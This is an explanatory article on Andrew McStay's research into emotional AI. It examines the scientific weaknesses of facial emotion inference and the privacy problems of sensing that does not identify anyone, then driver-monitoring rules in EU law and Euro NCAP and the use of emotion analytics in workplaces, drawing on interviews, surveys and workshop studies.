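# Andrew McStay on emotion sensing in cars, workplaces and education

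## What emotional AI infers, and how McStay studies it

Andrew McStay is Professor of Technology & Society at Bangor University in Wales, according to the Tech Policy Press profile *Andrew McStay*. He directs the Emotional AI Lab, whose members work at several universities. They study machines that infer what people feel from their faces, voices, bodies and words, and advise on how to design and regulate them. The lab says it is funded by competitive, peer-reviewed grants and sets its own research questions. McStay's regular co-authors include Vian Bakir, also at Bangor, and Lachlan Urquhart, who works on technology law at Edinburgh. Colleagues have written several of the lab's studies without him.

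"Emotional AI" is McStay's term for systems that infer, label and react to people's emotions, moods, attention or intentions using data about their bodies, voices or words. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024), which McStay co-wrote, describes the result as a simulated understanding of feeling. His wider label, "automated empathy", covers any system that identifies, judges and responds to emotion, attention, cognitive state or intention. *Automating empathy* (McStay and Bakir, 2023) ties that label to cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone feels without sharing the feeling. McStay doubts that machines can do even this. In *New open access book*, announcing his book on the subject, McStay (2023) called the premise "epistemologically problematic", questioning whether anyone can know a feeling this way.

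### Four kinds of inference

Developers sell several kinds of inference as emotional AI, and some are much harder than others. In *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, McStay and Urquhart (2022) list what carmakers hope to detect with driver-facing sensors. These include physical conditions such as fatigue and intoxication, named emotions such as anger, fear and joy, and affective states such as excitement and relaxation, which are general bodily or felt conditions not tied to a particular emotion. Driver monitoring also covers attention, meaning whether the driver is watching the road.

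Suppose a camera points at a person's face. The eyelids droop and stay shut for longer than a blink, the gaze is down and to the left, and the brow is low.

- **Fatigue.** Long eye closures are part of what falling asleep looks like, and a researcher can check the guess against something observable, such as slow reactions. Errors happen (a person reading a phone in their lap also lowers their eyelids), but the step from sign to conclusion is short.
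- **Attention.** The camera gives the direction of the eyes. The developer has to assume that the mind follows them, and people do stare at things while thinking about something else.
- **Affective state.** The same drooping, low-browed face fits someone relaxed and someone tired and tense, so the developer needs a further assumption about which bodily condition produces it.
- **Named emotion.** A lowered brow belongs to the standard picture of anger. But Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review by five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computing, point out that people also scowl in confusion or concentration. Nor is there an independent yardstick. Researchers mostly check an emotion label against what the person reports or what other people guess.

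McStay and Urquhart support part of this ordering, calling fatigue and sleepiness "arguably more reliable" targets than emotion or a driver's intention. They make this judgement in passing, without measuring reliability.

### Facial coding and the case against it

Much emotional AI relies on facial coding, software that classifies facial movements and treats them as signs of particular emotions. The software first finds a face in the image and locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then classifies movements, usually with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. That system assigns each visible movement a numbered "action unit", such as 4 for a lowered brow, 6 for raised cheeks and 12 for lip corners pulled up. Finally, a trained model converts the pattern into an emotion word with a confidence score, so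 that units 6 and 12 together are labelled "happiness". *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), a paper about an art installation on this technology, describes this last step as "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion". The score reflects how closely the face resembles the training examples for that word, not the probability that the person is happy.

The coding system itself does not identify feelings. The emotion words come from other work by Ekman and Friesen, which *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) summarises. In 1972 they reported that people from different cultures largely agreed when matching photographed faces to words for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Many systems still use those six categories.

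Software handles the middle step fairly well in good conditions. Barrett and colleagues report over 90% agreement with expert human coders when faces are frontal, well lit and posed. Accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest among 38 algorithms that used less controlled images. Those figures are old, and the reviewers expected the software to improve. Their main objection is to inferring emotion from movement, so it would apply even if the software detected movements perfectly.

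The reviewers make the objection under three headings. One is reliability, since people who feel an emotion often do not make the expected face. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In one field study, 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

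A facial expression is specific to an emotion if it appears only with that emotion. Most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion, and buyers of this software need that number. Suppose a person is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22% of those, or 11 times. If the same person also scowls in 4% of the other 950 moments, because of concentration or bright sun, that is another 38 scowls. Software that detects scowls perfectly and labels each one "anger" would be wrong about 38 of the 49, or more than three quarters.

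The remaining heading is generalisability. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. Barrett and colleagues also argue that the classic matching experiments inflate agreement by offering a short list of words. Given other options, participants have called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a later study, which found that professional actors portray the same emotion with many different faces. Acting an emotion is different from feeling it, but actors have good reason to use a recognisable expression if one exists.

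Faces still carry some information about emotion, since the expected expressions occur more often than chance for most of the emotions in the review. Researchers who favour the older theory explain the variation by saying that people mask their feelings through self-control or to follow social rules. That may be right, but it does little to help vendors, because their cameras record the masked expression.

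Developers have a better reply. Gawain Morrison, founder of the emotion-sensing company Sensum, told McStay and Urquhart that a decade of work combining psychology, biology and technology had made it possible to classify human states from one or more data streams. Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotional AI, suggested looking at changes over time instead of absolute values. This would help with a person whose brow always sits low, because the system would react only to changes from that person's usual expression.

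Barrett and colleagues partly agree. They think many weak signals, gathered from one person across many situations, might identify emotions where a face alone cannot. But they also report that no known pattern of bodily signals reliably distinguishes any one emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. So adding a heart-rate sensor to a camera does not solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to interpret a change in the signal. Morrison's claim needs testing in ordinary use, which he recommended for driver monitoring.

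McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, observes that understanding an expression in context takes more data and possibly more invasive practices. Improving accuracy therefore makes the privacy problem worse. McStay calls it "extreme" to dismiss the methods as pseudoscience akin to phrenology, but his own objection to these systems applies even if they work.

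### Intrusion without identification

Companies often defend emotional AI by saying that it identifies nobody. In the 2020 paper, McStay accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what privacy problem remains. He focuses on "soft biometrics", bodily traits such as smiles that are too common to single anyone out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data and sets strict conditions for biometric data that identify someone, such as fingerprints. A camera that logs smiles in a shop without linking them to anyone can therefore fall outside the GDPR.

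McStay argues that emotion sensing can be intrusive even when it doesn't identify anyone. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Orla Lynskey, in which data protection law offers little against an intrusive strip-search, while the human right to respect for private life plainly covers it. The search is wrong because of what someone does to the body, whether or not it produces a record. He adds that emotion sensing can also intrude on a group as a whole. Commuters who pass through the same station every day could be given a shared profile of emotional reactions, and advertisers could treat them differently using data they don't control. Both points appeal to dignity, which for McStay includes people's right to determine what happens to their own bodies and experience. Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International put it to him more bluntly: "it is still taking something from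 me".

A sceptic could answer that a strip-search involves force and exposure, unlike a tally of smiles. The argument seems strongest where the inference immediately affects the person, as when a billboard changes its advertisement according to the faces in front of it. It is weaker for counts that nobody acts on.

Between 2015 and 2017, McStay conducted 108 interviews, of which 33 dealt with systems that do not identify people: 21 with people in industry, 6 with campaign groups and 6 with lawyers and regulators. In September 2016 he ran a workshop in London where 21 people, ten of them from technology companies, drafted ethical rules. They agreed that any use of emotion data should be proportionate to its goal and never covert. McStay found a "weak consensus" on privacy. Companies and campaigners both wanted people to opt in and keep control, but the companies also worried about seeming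 creepy and scaring off clients. Interviewees in advertising and retail mostly did not share this consensus and saw little wrong with gathering emotion data in public spaces if it was not legally personal. McStay expected companies and campaigners to stop agreeing once the commercial risk faded, so he urged governments to regulate before then.

His third source was an online survey of 2,068 UK adults by the polling company ICM Unlimited in November 2015. These are the average responses across five uses of emotion detection:

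| Response | All adults | Aged 18–24 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not OK | 50.6% | 31.4% | 66.3% |
| OK if anonymous | 30.7% | 43.1% | 24.0% |
| OK if linked to identity | 8.3% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Don't know | 10.4% | 11.8% | 8.0% |

Half the public rejected the practice even with anonymity, so they did not share the professionals' consensus. McStay speculates that younger people might share it and that opposition will fade over the coming decades. One survey cannot show this, because today's young adults may grow warier as they age. The five uses in the survey were social media analysis, billboards, games, films and voice search, so the results do not directly measure attitudes to emotion sensing in cars, workplaces or schools.

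The EU AI Act has since gone further than the GDPR. It bans emotion inference at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, with some exceptions.

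### The 2021 workshops and the 2022 survey

The lab's later evidence on public attitudes comes mainly from two linked studies. For the first, researchers held ten online workshops with 46 people in August 2021. Three workshops were for people aged 65 and over (13 people), three for those aged 18 to 34 (12), two for people who identify as disabled (10) and two for people from UK ethnic minorities (11) (Laffer, 2023, *Attitudes Towards Emotional Artificial Intelligence Use*).

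These were design fiction workshops, in which a group discusses a short interactive story about a plausible technology. A moderator led each group through a day in the life of one character, who encounters seven everyday uses of emotional AI, including one in a hire car and one in a tool that evaluates sales calls. Each episode opened with a neutral description and a yes-or-no choice, then showed one good outcome and one bad one. The method gives people something concrete to discuss, which helps when few of them have knowingly used the technology.

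It also has drawbacks. Participants reacted to outcomes the researchers had written, and the moderator could steer them. One of the prompts that Bakir and colleagues print from the social media episode is whether emotional profiling would "make it worse". Groups typically had four or five people, so the workshops can show what reasons people give, but not how common those reasons are. The age groups left out everyone between 35 and 64, though the other four groups had no such limit.

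The second study was meant to supply the missing scale. ICM Unlimited surveyed 2,068 UK adults online from 29 June to 1 July 2022, coincidentally the same sample size as in the separate 2015 survey, and weighted the sample to match the population. In *Emotional AI Survey, UK*, McStay, Bakir and colleagues (2023) describe 38 closed questions on ten use cases, with positive and negative statements about each. Bakir and colleagues acknowledge that an online survey misses people without internet access, makes a complex topic hard to explain and provides no way to check whether respondents are paying attention. Closed questions also record agreement with statements someone else wrote, and respondents may never have thought about the matter before.

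Both studies cover transport. The workshops also included the sales-call tool but no classroom. The survey asked about education, but its published list of topics does not mention the workplace.

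## Cars: driver monitoring and the claim that data are not stored

In-cabin sensing uses cameras and other sensors to infer whether a car's occupants are tired, distracted, drunk or upset. Carmakers often choose a camera facing the driver because it costs less than a mix of sensors. McStay and Urquhart list other options, including heart-rate and breathing sensors, voice analysis, and touch sensors in the seats and steering wheel. Doerfler and Stark, in *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), examined 11 patents from Affectiva and Cerence, two leading suppliers. One Affectiva patent goes further, covering grunts, sighs and yawns as well as speech, and including antisocial behaviour among the states to infer. Companies can, however, patent technology they have not put in a car.

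Cars differ from workplaces and schools because public policy promotes emotion sensing in them. In *New paper*, a short note announcing his study with Urquhart, McStay expected that many uses of emotional AI would never arrive, but observed that cars attract "policy investment" as well as money. The EU aims to end road deaths by 2050 under its Vision Zero policy, which accepts that drivers make mistakes and relies heavily on technology to limit the damage. Emotional AI companies can expect steadier income from this market than they had from advertising research.

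### What the law and the safety ratings ask for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes two driver warnings compulsory. The drowsiness warning has applied to new models since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission (2021). The distraction warning applies to new models from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). McStay and Urquhart also describe breath tests as compulsory, but the regulation requires only a standard connection for anyone who wants to fit an alcohol lock.

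Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the drowsiness system works from the car's behaviour and need not monitor the driver directly. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and wanders more within the lane. The system switches on above 70 km/h and must warn the driver by level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Manufacturers may add physiological measurements as a back-up, but the system must work without biometric information.

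The distraction warning usually involves a camera. Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine, describes an infrared camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks down, for instance at a phone in the lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. The rules allow the camera but forbid the system to identify anyone, and the driver can switch off at least the warnings until the car next starts.

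Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars, asks for more. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts earned two points before 2026 and can now earn 25, although the scoring system changed at the same time. Euro NCAP (2025) now marks cars in four areas, each out of 100, and driver monitoring belongs to the area called "safe driving". Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides the 25 points as follows:

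| Driver's state | What the system has to detect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3–4 seconds | 5 |
| Short distractions | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated glances at a phone | 5 |
| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the sleepiness scale, or an equivalent | 2 |
| Other impairment | Effects of alcohol or drugs, for example | 2 |
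| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1–2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning | 2 |

For full marks the car must also act on what it detects. If the driver is distracted, for example, the collision warning or emergency brake has to trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual.

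Neither the EU rules nor the ratings require carmakers to detect named emotions. A carmaker can obey the law and earn all 25 points without inferring that a driver is angry, so road-safety policy cannot by itself justify looking for anger or joy.

### Thirteen experts

McStay and Urquhart studied this market before most of the rules applied. Between March and July 2020, they interviewed 13 experts, but no ordinary drivers, for about an hour each on subjects including engineering, insurance, privacy and emotional AI. Five of the experts worked on IEEE P7014, a draft ethics standard for machines that simulate empathy, so the group may have overrepresented people who believe standards can make the technology acceptable.

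The researchers sorted the transcripts into five themes: safety, data flow, context (whether a system can make sense of a person and their situation), trust, and governance. All the interviewees thought using data about emotion was ethically debatable, but they disagreed about much else.

Ben Bland, who chaired the IEEE group, considered saving lives a much stronger reason for sensing than improving a video game. Seth Grimes called detecting anger or drowsiness to prevent crashes "dumb" and saw it as a product for expensive cars that was "trying to discover a market". Regulation has since created a market for drowsiness warnings, but not for anger detection.

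Randy Soper, a data scientist, imagined systems that act as a kind of conscience and coach people towards better decisions. Gary Burnett, an expert on how people interact with vehicles, also wanted cars to encourage positive emotions, but warned that trying to do so could distract the driver. Ken Bell, a consultant, proposed asking whether a system serves the person it senses ("nudging") or manipulates that person for its owner's ends ("sludging"). This test works well for a seat that vibrates when the driver nods off, but is harder to apply to a car that suggests a coffee stop, because the stop benefits both the tired driver and any café that paid for the suggestion.

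Drivers still need monitoring in cars with self-driving technology. Burnett pointed to "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can hand control back when something goes wrong. Such a car must detect whether the person taking over is awake and calm enough to drive, and may have to pull over if not.

### Testing the safety case

The case for sensing rests on four premises:

1. Tired and distracted drivers kill people.
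2. Sensors can detect tiredness and distraction.
3. Warnings prevent crashes.
4. Data that the car discards immediately harm nobody.

Official figures loosely support the claim about deaths. According to the regulation, 25,300 people died on EU roads in 2017, a number that had barely changed in four years. The Commission estimates that fatigue plays a part in 10–25% of crashes and distraction in 10–30%. The estimates cover all crashes, not only fatal ones, and the ranges are wide because investigators struggle to establish afterwards what a driver was doing. The Commission offers no such estimate for anger or any other emotion.

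Drowsiness warning systems are compulsory, but they can pass the required test while missing many cases of drowsiness. Manufacturers must test the system on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. For each person, the tester divides the number of correct warnings by the number of times that person became drowsy, and then averages the results. The system passes if the average exceeds 40%, or 35% in tests on open roads. If ten people each become drowsy once in a simulator, a system that warns five of them passes. A manufacturer can instead show that the system achieves more than 20% for nearly all drivers. The Commission justifies the low thresholds by citing "the relative immaturity of existing technologies".

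The pass mark for drowsiness also leaves out false alarms and counts only missed cases, as does the official spot check for distraction. Both sets of rules require manufacturers to keep errors down, but a system that warned drivers far too often could still do well on these measures. Euro NCAP has acknowledged complaints about annoying warnings, and now assesses driver assistance in real-world driving as well as on the test track.

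Some drivers may get worse protection than others. Doerfler and Stark warn that emotion recognition works less well on darker-skinned people, and that an error in a moving car could be disastrous. The distraction spot check can use a single test driver who by default has no glasses, hat or beard, although the manufacturer must also submit evidence from a representative group. Euro NCAP is stricter and requires manufacturers to show that the system works across the full range of skin tones, for drivers aged 16 to 80, and for people with beards or face masks.

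The claim that warnings reduce crashes has the least support. Approval tests check whether a warning sounds, not what the driver does next, and a tired driver may mute it and keep driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fatigue plays a part in 15% of crashes, the system detects 40% of those cases, and half the warned drivers stop in time. The warnings would then prevent 3% of crashes once every car had them. The true figure could be higher or lower, but the example shows how the benefit shrinks at each step. Even 3% would be worth having. McStay and Urquhart left open whether sensing would reduce deaths, and the Commission's first evaluation of the regulation's safety measures is not due until July 2027.

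### What remains after the car deletes the face

The car industry answers privacy concerns with "sensing, not storage", meaning that the vehicle processes bodily data on board and discards them at once. Richard Schram of Euro NCAP gave this assurance when asked about privacy at an industry webinar. The regulation makes much of this a legal requirement for the two compulsory warnings, which manufacturers must design to delete data immediately after processing and never make the data available to third parties.

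McStay and Urquhart answer with an example. A camera and a heart-rate sensor pick up the first signs of fatigue, and the car suggests some upbeat music. It then deletes the image and the heart-rate reading, as promised. But the music service keeps a record of the suggestion, and someone could work out from it that the driver was probably tired.

How much someone can learn from the record depends on how often the car makes the same suggestion for other reasons. Suppose a driver is tired in 100 of 1,000 moments at the wheel, and the car suggests upbeat music in 80 of those moments and in 45 of the other 900. Then the driver was tired for 80 of the 125 recorded suggestions, or 64%. Without the record, someone would have guessed 10%. One entry proves little about one evening, but months of entries could show when a person usually drives tired.

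The deletion rule does not clearly cover this record, because it applies to data from the two compulsory warnings and the music suggestion comes from an entertainment system. The GDPR would still apply if the record could be linked to a person. McStay and Urquhart add that even very brief processing of personal data may fall under the GDPR, so deleting data quickly does not remove the need for a legal basis. Consent is hard to rely on in a car, because European data protection authorities do not let companies bundle it into a sales or leasing contract, and someone who borrows the car may not know that it senses anything.

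Safety features can leave similar traces. Euro NCAP allows a car to respond to drowsiness by suggesting rest areas on the navigation system, which may keep its own history. It also allows the car to leave its emergency braking on a more sensitive setting until the end of the journey, so some trace of the inference has to last that long. A setting that resets when the driver parks seems harmless, but the industry can defend only the claim that the car does not store images of the driver's face, which is narrower than the claim that data are not stored.

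### Insurers, courts and driving style

Sensors installed for safety can acquire other uses (scope creep). Gawain Morrison told McStay and Urquhart that carmakers need a return on what they spend on in-cabin sensing. He expected this to lead to selling to passengers, perhaps with a 10% higher fare for those who opt out. Burnett thought manufacturers would want the data for marketing and product development, but that their dislike of sharing it would give some accidental protection. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert, was less reassured, because connected cars already send out personal information without the driver's consent. She wanted emotion data to have the same protection as health records.

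Duncan Minty, a consultant on insurance ethics, explained that removing names would not stop insurers from using the data. Insurers have long priced people in groups of, say, 10,000. They can decide that a customer resembles drivers who often seem tired and set the premium accordingly, without knowing anything about that customer's face. When setting premiums, they can tolerate errors as long as the whole portfolio performs well, although a safe driver in the wrong group pays too much. Accuracy matters more when an insurer uses emotional data to reject a claim, because it then has to defend a judgement about one person under a contract. Minty also noted that most carmakers have their own insurance company and could start pricing the risk themselves.

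An insurer may not need bodily data to infer a driver's emotions. Soper suggested inferring them from the car's movements and location, and Morrison gave examples such as lane position, acceleration and braking. High engine revs on a flat, empty road could count as "aggressive" driving. The EU's drowsiness warning similarly infers a bodily condition from steering. Rules that protect only data about faces and heartbeats therefore miss a large part of the problem. The inference may also be wrong, as when a driver revs the engine because the gearbox is unfamiliar.

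After a crash, a record of the driver's state could help or hurt the driver. Morrison described someone who ignores a fatigue warning, drives on and causes an accident, and he expected a record of the warning to exist. Burnett described a partly automated car that crashes, after which the manufacturer and driver dispute whether the driver was asleep when the car tried to hand over control. A driver who was awake would want a record showing this, so deleting the data immediately does not always serve the driver.

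EU policy is divided on how authorities may use in-vehicle data. McStay and Urquhart cite a road-safety strategy that would give member states access to the data to settle liability. But the crash recorder that the regulation requires holds anonymised data, which authorities may use only for accident research.

### Which limits have become law

McStay and Urquhart support processing the data locally, denying third parties access to it, treating in-car emotional AI as high-risk, and setting common standards that outsiders can check. The regulation already requires local processing and bars third-party access for the compulsory warnings, but not for entertainment or comfort systems.

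They argued that driver monitoring should count as high-risk under the 2021 draft of the AI Act for two reasons. First, they considered it a safety component, because its failure could leave a distracted driver unwarned or return control to someone asleep, and cars need outside approval before sale. Second, the draft listed biometric identification as high-risk, and they argued that paired phones and user accounts in the cabin would make it easy to single out a person, even if the emotion sensor alone could not identify anyone.

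The safety argument still holds, but it has much less effect than hoped. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that the final AI Act classes an AI safety component as high-risk if it must pass third-party assessment under vehicle-approval law. But most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to such systems, and several of those only amend other laws. The first of these, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, requires regulators to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write detailed rules for aviation security equipment. The 2024 Act amended vehicle law in a similar way. Duties on training data, transparency and human oversight will therefore bind makers of driver monitoring systems only if vehicle rules include them.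 The Commission could add them to the further distraction rules it plans by July 2027, which may cover mental as well as visual distraction.

Holistic AI, an AI governance company, points out that systems outside vehicle-approval law face the Act's ordinary tests. Software that reads a driver's face to choose music for their mood would count as emotion recognition and therefore be high-risk. Fatigue detection would not, because the Act's recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue from its definition of emotion. The Act therefore places heavier direct duties on music software than on safety equipment such as brakes. There is some logic to this seemingly backwards result, since authorities test safety equipment before sale but do not test music software. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, however, so a system that infers anger from engine revs falls outside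 that category.

Outside scrutiny has made the least progress. Every interviewee with direct knowledge of the car industry described it as secretive, and Morrison called it a "paranoid industry". McStay and Urquhart complained in 2022 that Euro NCAP left companies to set their own standards. Euro NCAP's current protocol is public and specific, which answers part of that complaint, but the evidence behind a score is harder to see. For both compulsory warnings, manufacturers disclose the list of inputs only to the approval authority or the technical service, the body that carries out the tests. The technical service may not pass the list of secondary measurements to the authority. For drowsiness warnings, these measurements can include physiological signals, so the authority may approve a car without learning which ones it uses.

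The IEEE, an international engineering body, published the finished version of P7014 as IEEE 7014-2024. The standard sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. Karen Bennet, a developer who worked on the draft, said something like it was needed because her engineers kept asking whether what they were doing was right, and high-level principles gave them little help when they were adjusting an algorithm. A shared standard can give engineers a procedure to follow and something to cite when a manager disagrees.

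Companies can also ignore IEEE 7014-2024, because it is voluntary. Angelo Ferraro, another of the draft's developers, doubted that people whose careers depend on a start-up could judge grey areas fairly. Euro NCAP's ratings are also voluntary, but carmakers follow them because buyers see the star ratings. Carmakers would have a similar reason to follow IEEE 7014-2024 if Euro NCAP awarded points for doing so, or if approval authorities asked for proof of compliance.

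## Workplaces: emotion analytics and the power of employers

Most objections to emotion analytics at work stem from the imbalance of power between employers and employees. Employees usually have to work with whatever their employer installs, and that employer also decides their pay, shifts and dismissal. Motorists have more choice, since those who dislike a driver-facing camera can mute its warnings or keep an older car.

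### What employers can buy

Call centres can buy software that scores voices. *Bosses without a heart* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes two suppliers. Empath, a Japanese company, lets managers read their staff's moods to assess wellbeing, while Cogito, from Boston, gauges the tone of customers. Vendors may promise to detect frustration, stress, empathy or a vulnerable customer, according to *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* in the trade publication CX Today. The result can appear on a quality dashboard, trigger a prompt to the agent during the call, or determine where the system routes the call.

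Other products monitor meetings, text and the body. *Emotional AI and the future of wellbeing in the post‑pandemic workplace* (Mantello and Ho, 2023) reports that companies now use software designed for testing advertisements to gauge how attentive employees are in remote meetings. Text tools label a conversation positive, negative or neutral from the words in it. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) describes wearables, including earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats, that measure signals such as heart rate, breathing and skin conductance. A "stress" score is a much stronger claim than a count of negative words, because it describes a person rather than a conversation.

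McStay's 2023 book shares the title *Automating empathy* with the chapter he wrote with Bakir. It examines how bodies and voices are assessed in physical workplaces and online, and how indirect signs are used to gauge emotion in gig work. McStay concludes that automated empathy and its deployment must be "inverted" if these systems are to function ethically. One natural reading is that workplace systems should start from what workers need to know rather than what managers want to know.

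Mantello and colleagues earlier called McStay a "proponent" who believes that well-regulated emotional AI could help managers understand their staff. They contrasted him with labour scholars who see it as another tool of exploitation. The label fits his refusal to dismiss the methods as pseudoscience, but not his call in the book to reverse the current approach.

### A fictional system in a call centre

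*Working with Affective Computing* (Urquhart, Laffer and Miranda, 2022), a lab study that McStay did not co-author, reports how the 46 workshop participants reacted to a story about one such product. In the story, a manager's email introduces a system called AffecTECH to a call centre. The system evaluates sales staff from their voices and other biometric data, gives them immediate feedback, and keeps the records for managers to use in appraisals. Two colleagues who have tried it then give their opinions, one favourable and one not.

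Some participants saw advantages. Elias, in one of the younger groups, thought the system could show people where to improve and help the company train them. Paul expected it to reduce favouritism by judging everyone by the same standard. Yasmine, in an ethnic minority group, preferred it to a supervisor's assessment because she could question a score without seeming to undermine anyone's authority. Older participants were the most positive about its help with difficult customers.

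But a standard that is the same for everyone can still be wrong. Emily, in one of the disabled groups, pointed out that a dry or sarcastic joke might be right for a particular customer even though the system records it as rudeness. Alice observed that a chirpy voice suits someone selling holidays but not someone selling life insurance.

Most participants were ambivalent or hostile. Linda feared that someone could lose their job because of the system and thought the constant alerts "must be horrendous". Phillip imagined an automatic email dismissing an employee who had never spoken to anyone about the problem. Worries about mental health were strongest in the two disabled groups, which had only ten people between them. Penny argued that people with anxiety, depression or panic attacks can do the job well, but that monitoring would put them under even more stress. Patrick, also in a disabled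 group, feared that monitoring would favour some kinds of people over others.

Tom, in a younger group, proposed a "no detriment policy", and some participants would accept the system only if it benefited employees. Tom's policy is attractive but hard to enforce. A manager barred from punishing low scores could still give the best shifts to people with high scores, which leaves everyone else worse off. Managers also cannot forget a score they have seen, so the policy would work best if the employer never received individual scores.

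### Two larger studies

Mantello and colleagues, who are also linked to the lab, surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at an international university in Japan. They sent the survey to 14 online classes between July and December 2020. To measure attitudes, they averaged answers to three questions on five-point scales:

- Should a company manager use AI or smart algorithms to measure employees' performance?
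- Should a manager use them to screen job applicants?
- Is the respondent worried about protecting their autonomy at work as these tools spread?

On this measure, 52% were worried, including about 58% of women and 44% of men. Students with higher incomes, business students and those who considered themselves familiar with AI tended to worry less. The researchers suggest that this last group may be unaware of the technology's biases, although the survey did not test what they knew about bias.

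None of the three questions mentions emotion, so the study measures attitudes to management by algorithm, even though the paper presents the results as attitudes to emotional AI. The researchers also conclude that students fear being managed by AI more than losing their jobs to it. But the concern students chose most often (55%, compared with 46% for unemployment) was how machines affect "our behavior and interaction", which need not involve a boss.

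The paper's contrast between East Asia and the West also needs care. About 64% of Japanese students were "accepting", a category that includes neutral scores, compared with 42% of Chinese students. Three quarters of the European and North American students were worried, but the sample included only 37 of them. The researchers suggest Confucian culture as the reason for the contrast, but it cannot by itself explain why Chinese students were 22 percentage points less accepting than Japanese students, a wider gap than the roughly 17 points between Chinese and Western students.

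In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers about emotion AI from 395 US adults, deliberately recruiting more people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. Participants first read scenarios in which the technology might help them, yet about 32% saw no benefit to themselves. Others named benefits such as better wellbeing or less bias, usually alongside fears about their jobs and health. Some expected to perform emotions to suit the system, and others expected to quit.

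The American answers closely match those from the British workshops on both hopes and fears. But all three studies mostly record what people expect, and none followed employees before and after an employer installed such a system.

### Consent, error and power

The argument against emotion analytics at work is that workers cannot freely refuse it, the readings are unreliable, and workers, as the weaker party, bear the harm from errors and pressure.

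The claim about consent has strong legal support. EU data protection authorities advised in 2017 that consent can rarely justify processing employees' data, because employees do not give it freely. Penny made the same point when she said that a worker who disliked the system could only quit. Some workers, such as those with scarce skills, are exceptions, but a rule for whole workplaces cannot depend on them.

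Lack of consent does not by itself rule out monitoring, though. Employers record working hours and sales without asking permission. Urquhart and colleagues explain that an employer can process personal data because the employment contract requires it, or because of a legitimate interest that it has weighed against the worker's interests. The employer then has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why collecting emotion data is harder to justify than recording hours or sales.

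One problem with emotion analytics at work is that it is unreliable. The general problems with inferring emotion from faces and bodies apply, and call-centre work adds another, because agents have to sound cheerful whether or not they feel it. If the employer only cares how agents sound to customers, it can assess that directly without guessing at their feelings.

Analysing more calls does not solve the problem either. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of calls, but a system that misreads a worker's accent, flat voice or dry humour will make the same mistake every day, leaving the worker with a long and apparently consistent record of rudeness.

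That record costs the employer little, but the worker may lose a bonus or a job because of it. The worker may also struggle to challenge it. Mantello and Ho point out that employees may not know when a system is recording them and that vendors often keep their methods secret. Human supervisors also misjudge people. Yasmine's preference for the machine is a reasonable response to a bad supervisor, but only if workers can contest the score and someone has the authority to change it.

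### Would perfect accuracy or a focus on wellbeing help?

If a system never made a mistake, it would no longer count Emily's joke as rudeness, and Paul's hope for fairer appraisals would look much stronger. But an agent who politely handles an insulting customer could no longer keep her anger to herself. Her manager could also see that she resents a new rota, or that she has been low for weeks, even though her work is fine. Corvite and colleagues likewise argue that some harms would persist after developers had dealt with accuracy and bias. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, considers the same hypothetical and defends the social value of emotional expressions.

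A perfectly accurate system would therefore answer the objection about errors but strengthen the objection about employers' power. People would still disagree about whether employers are entitled to know how staff feel or only how they behave. Someone who thinks feelings are a legitimate part of the job, for example in care work, will find such a system much less troubling.

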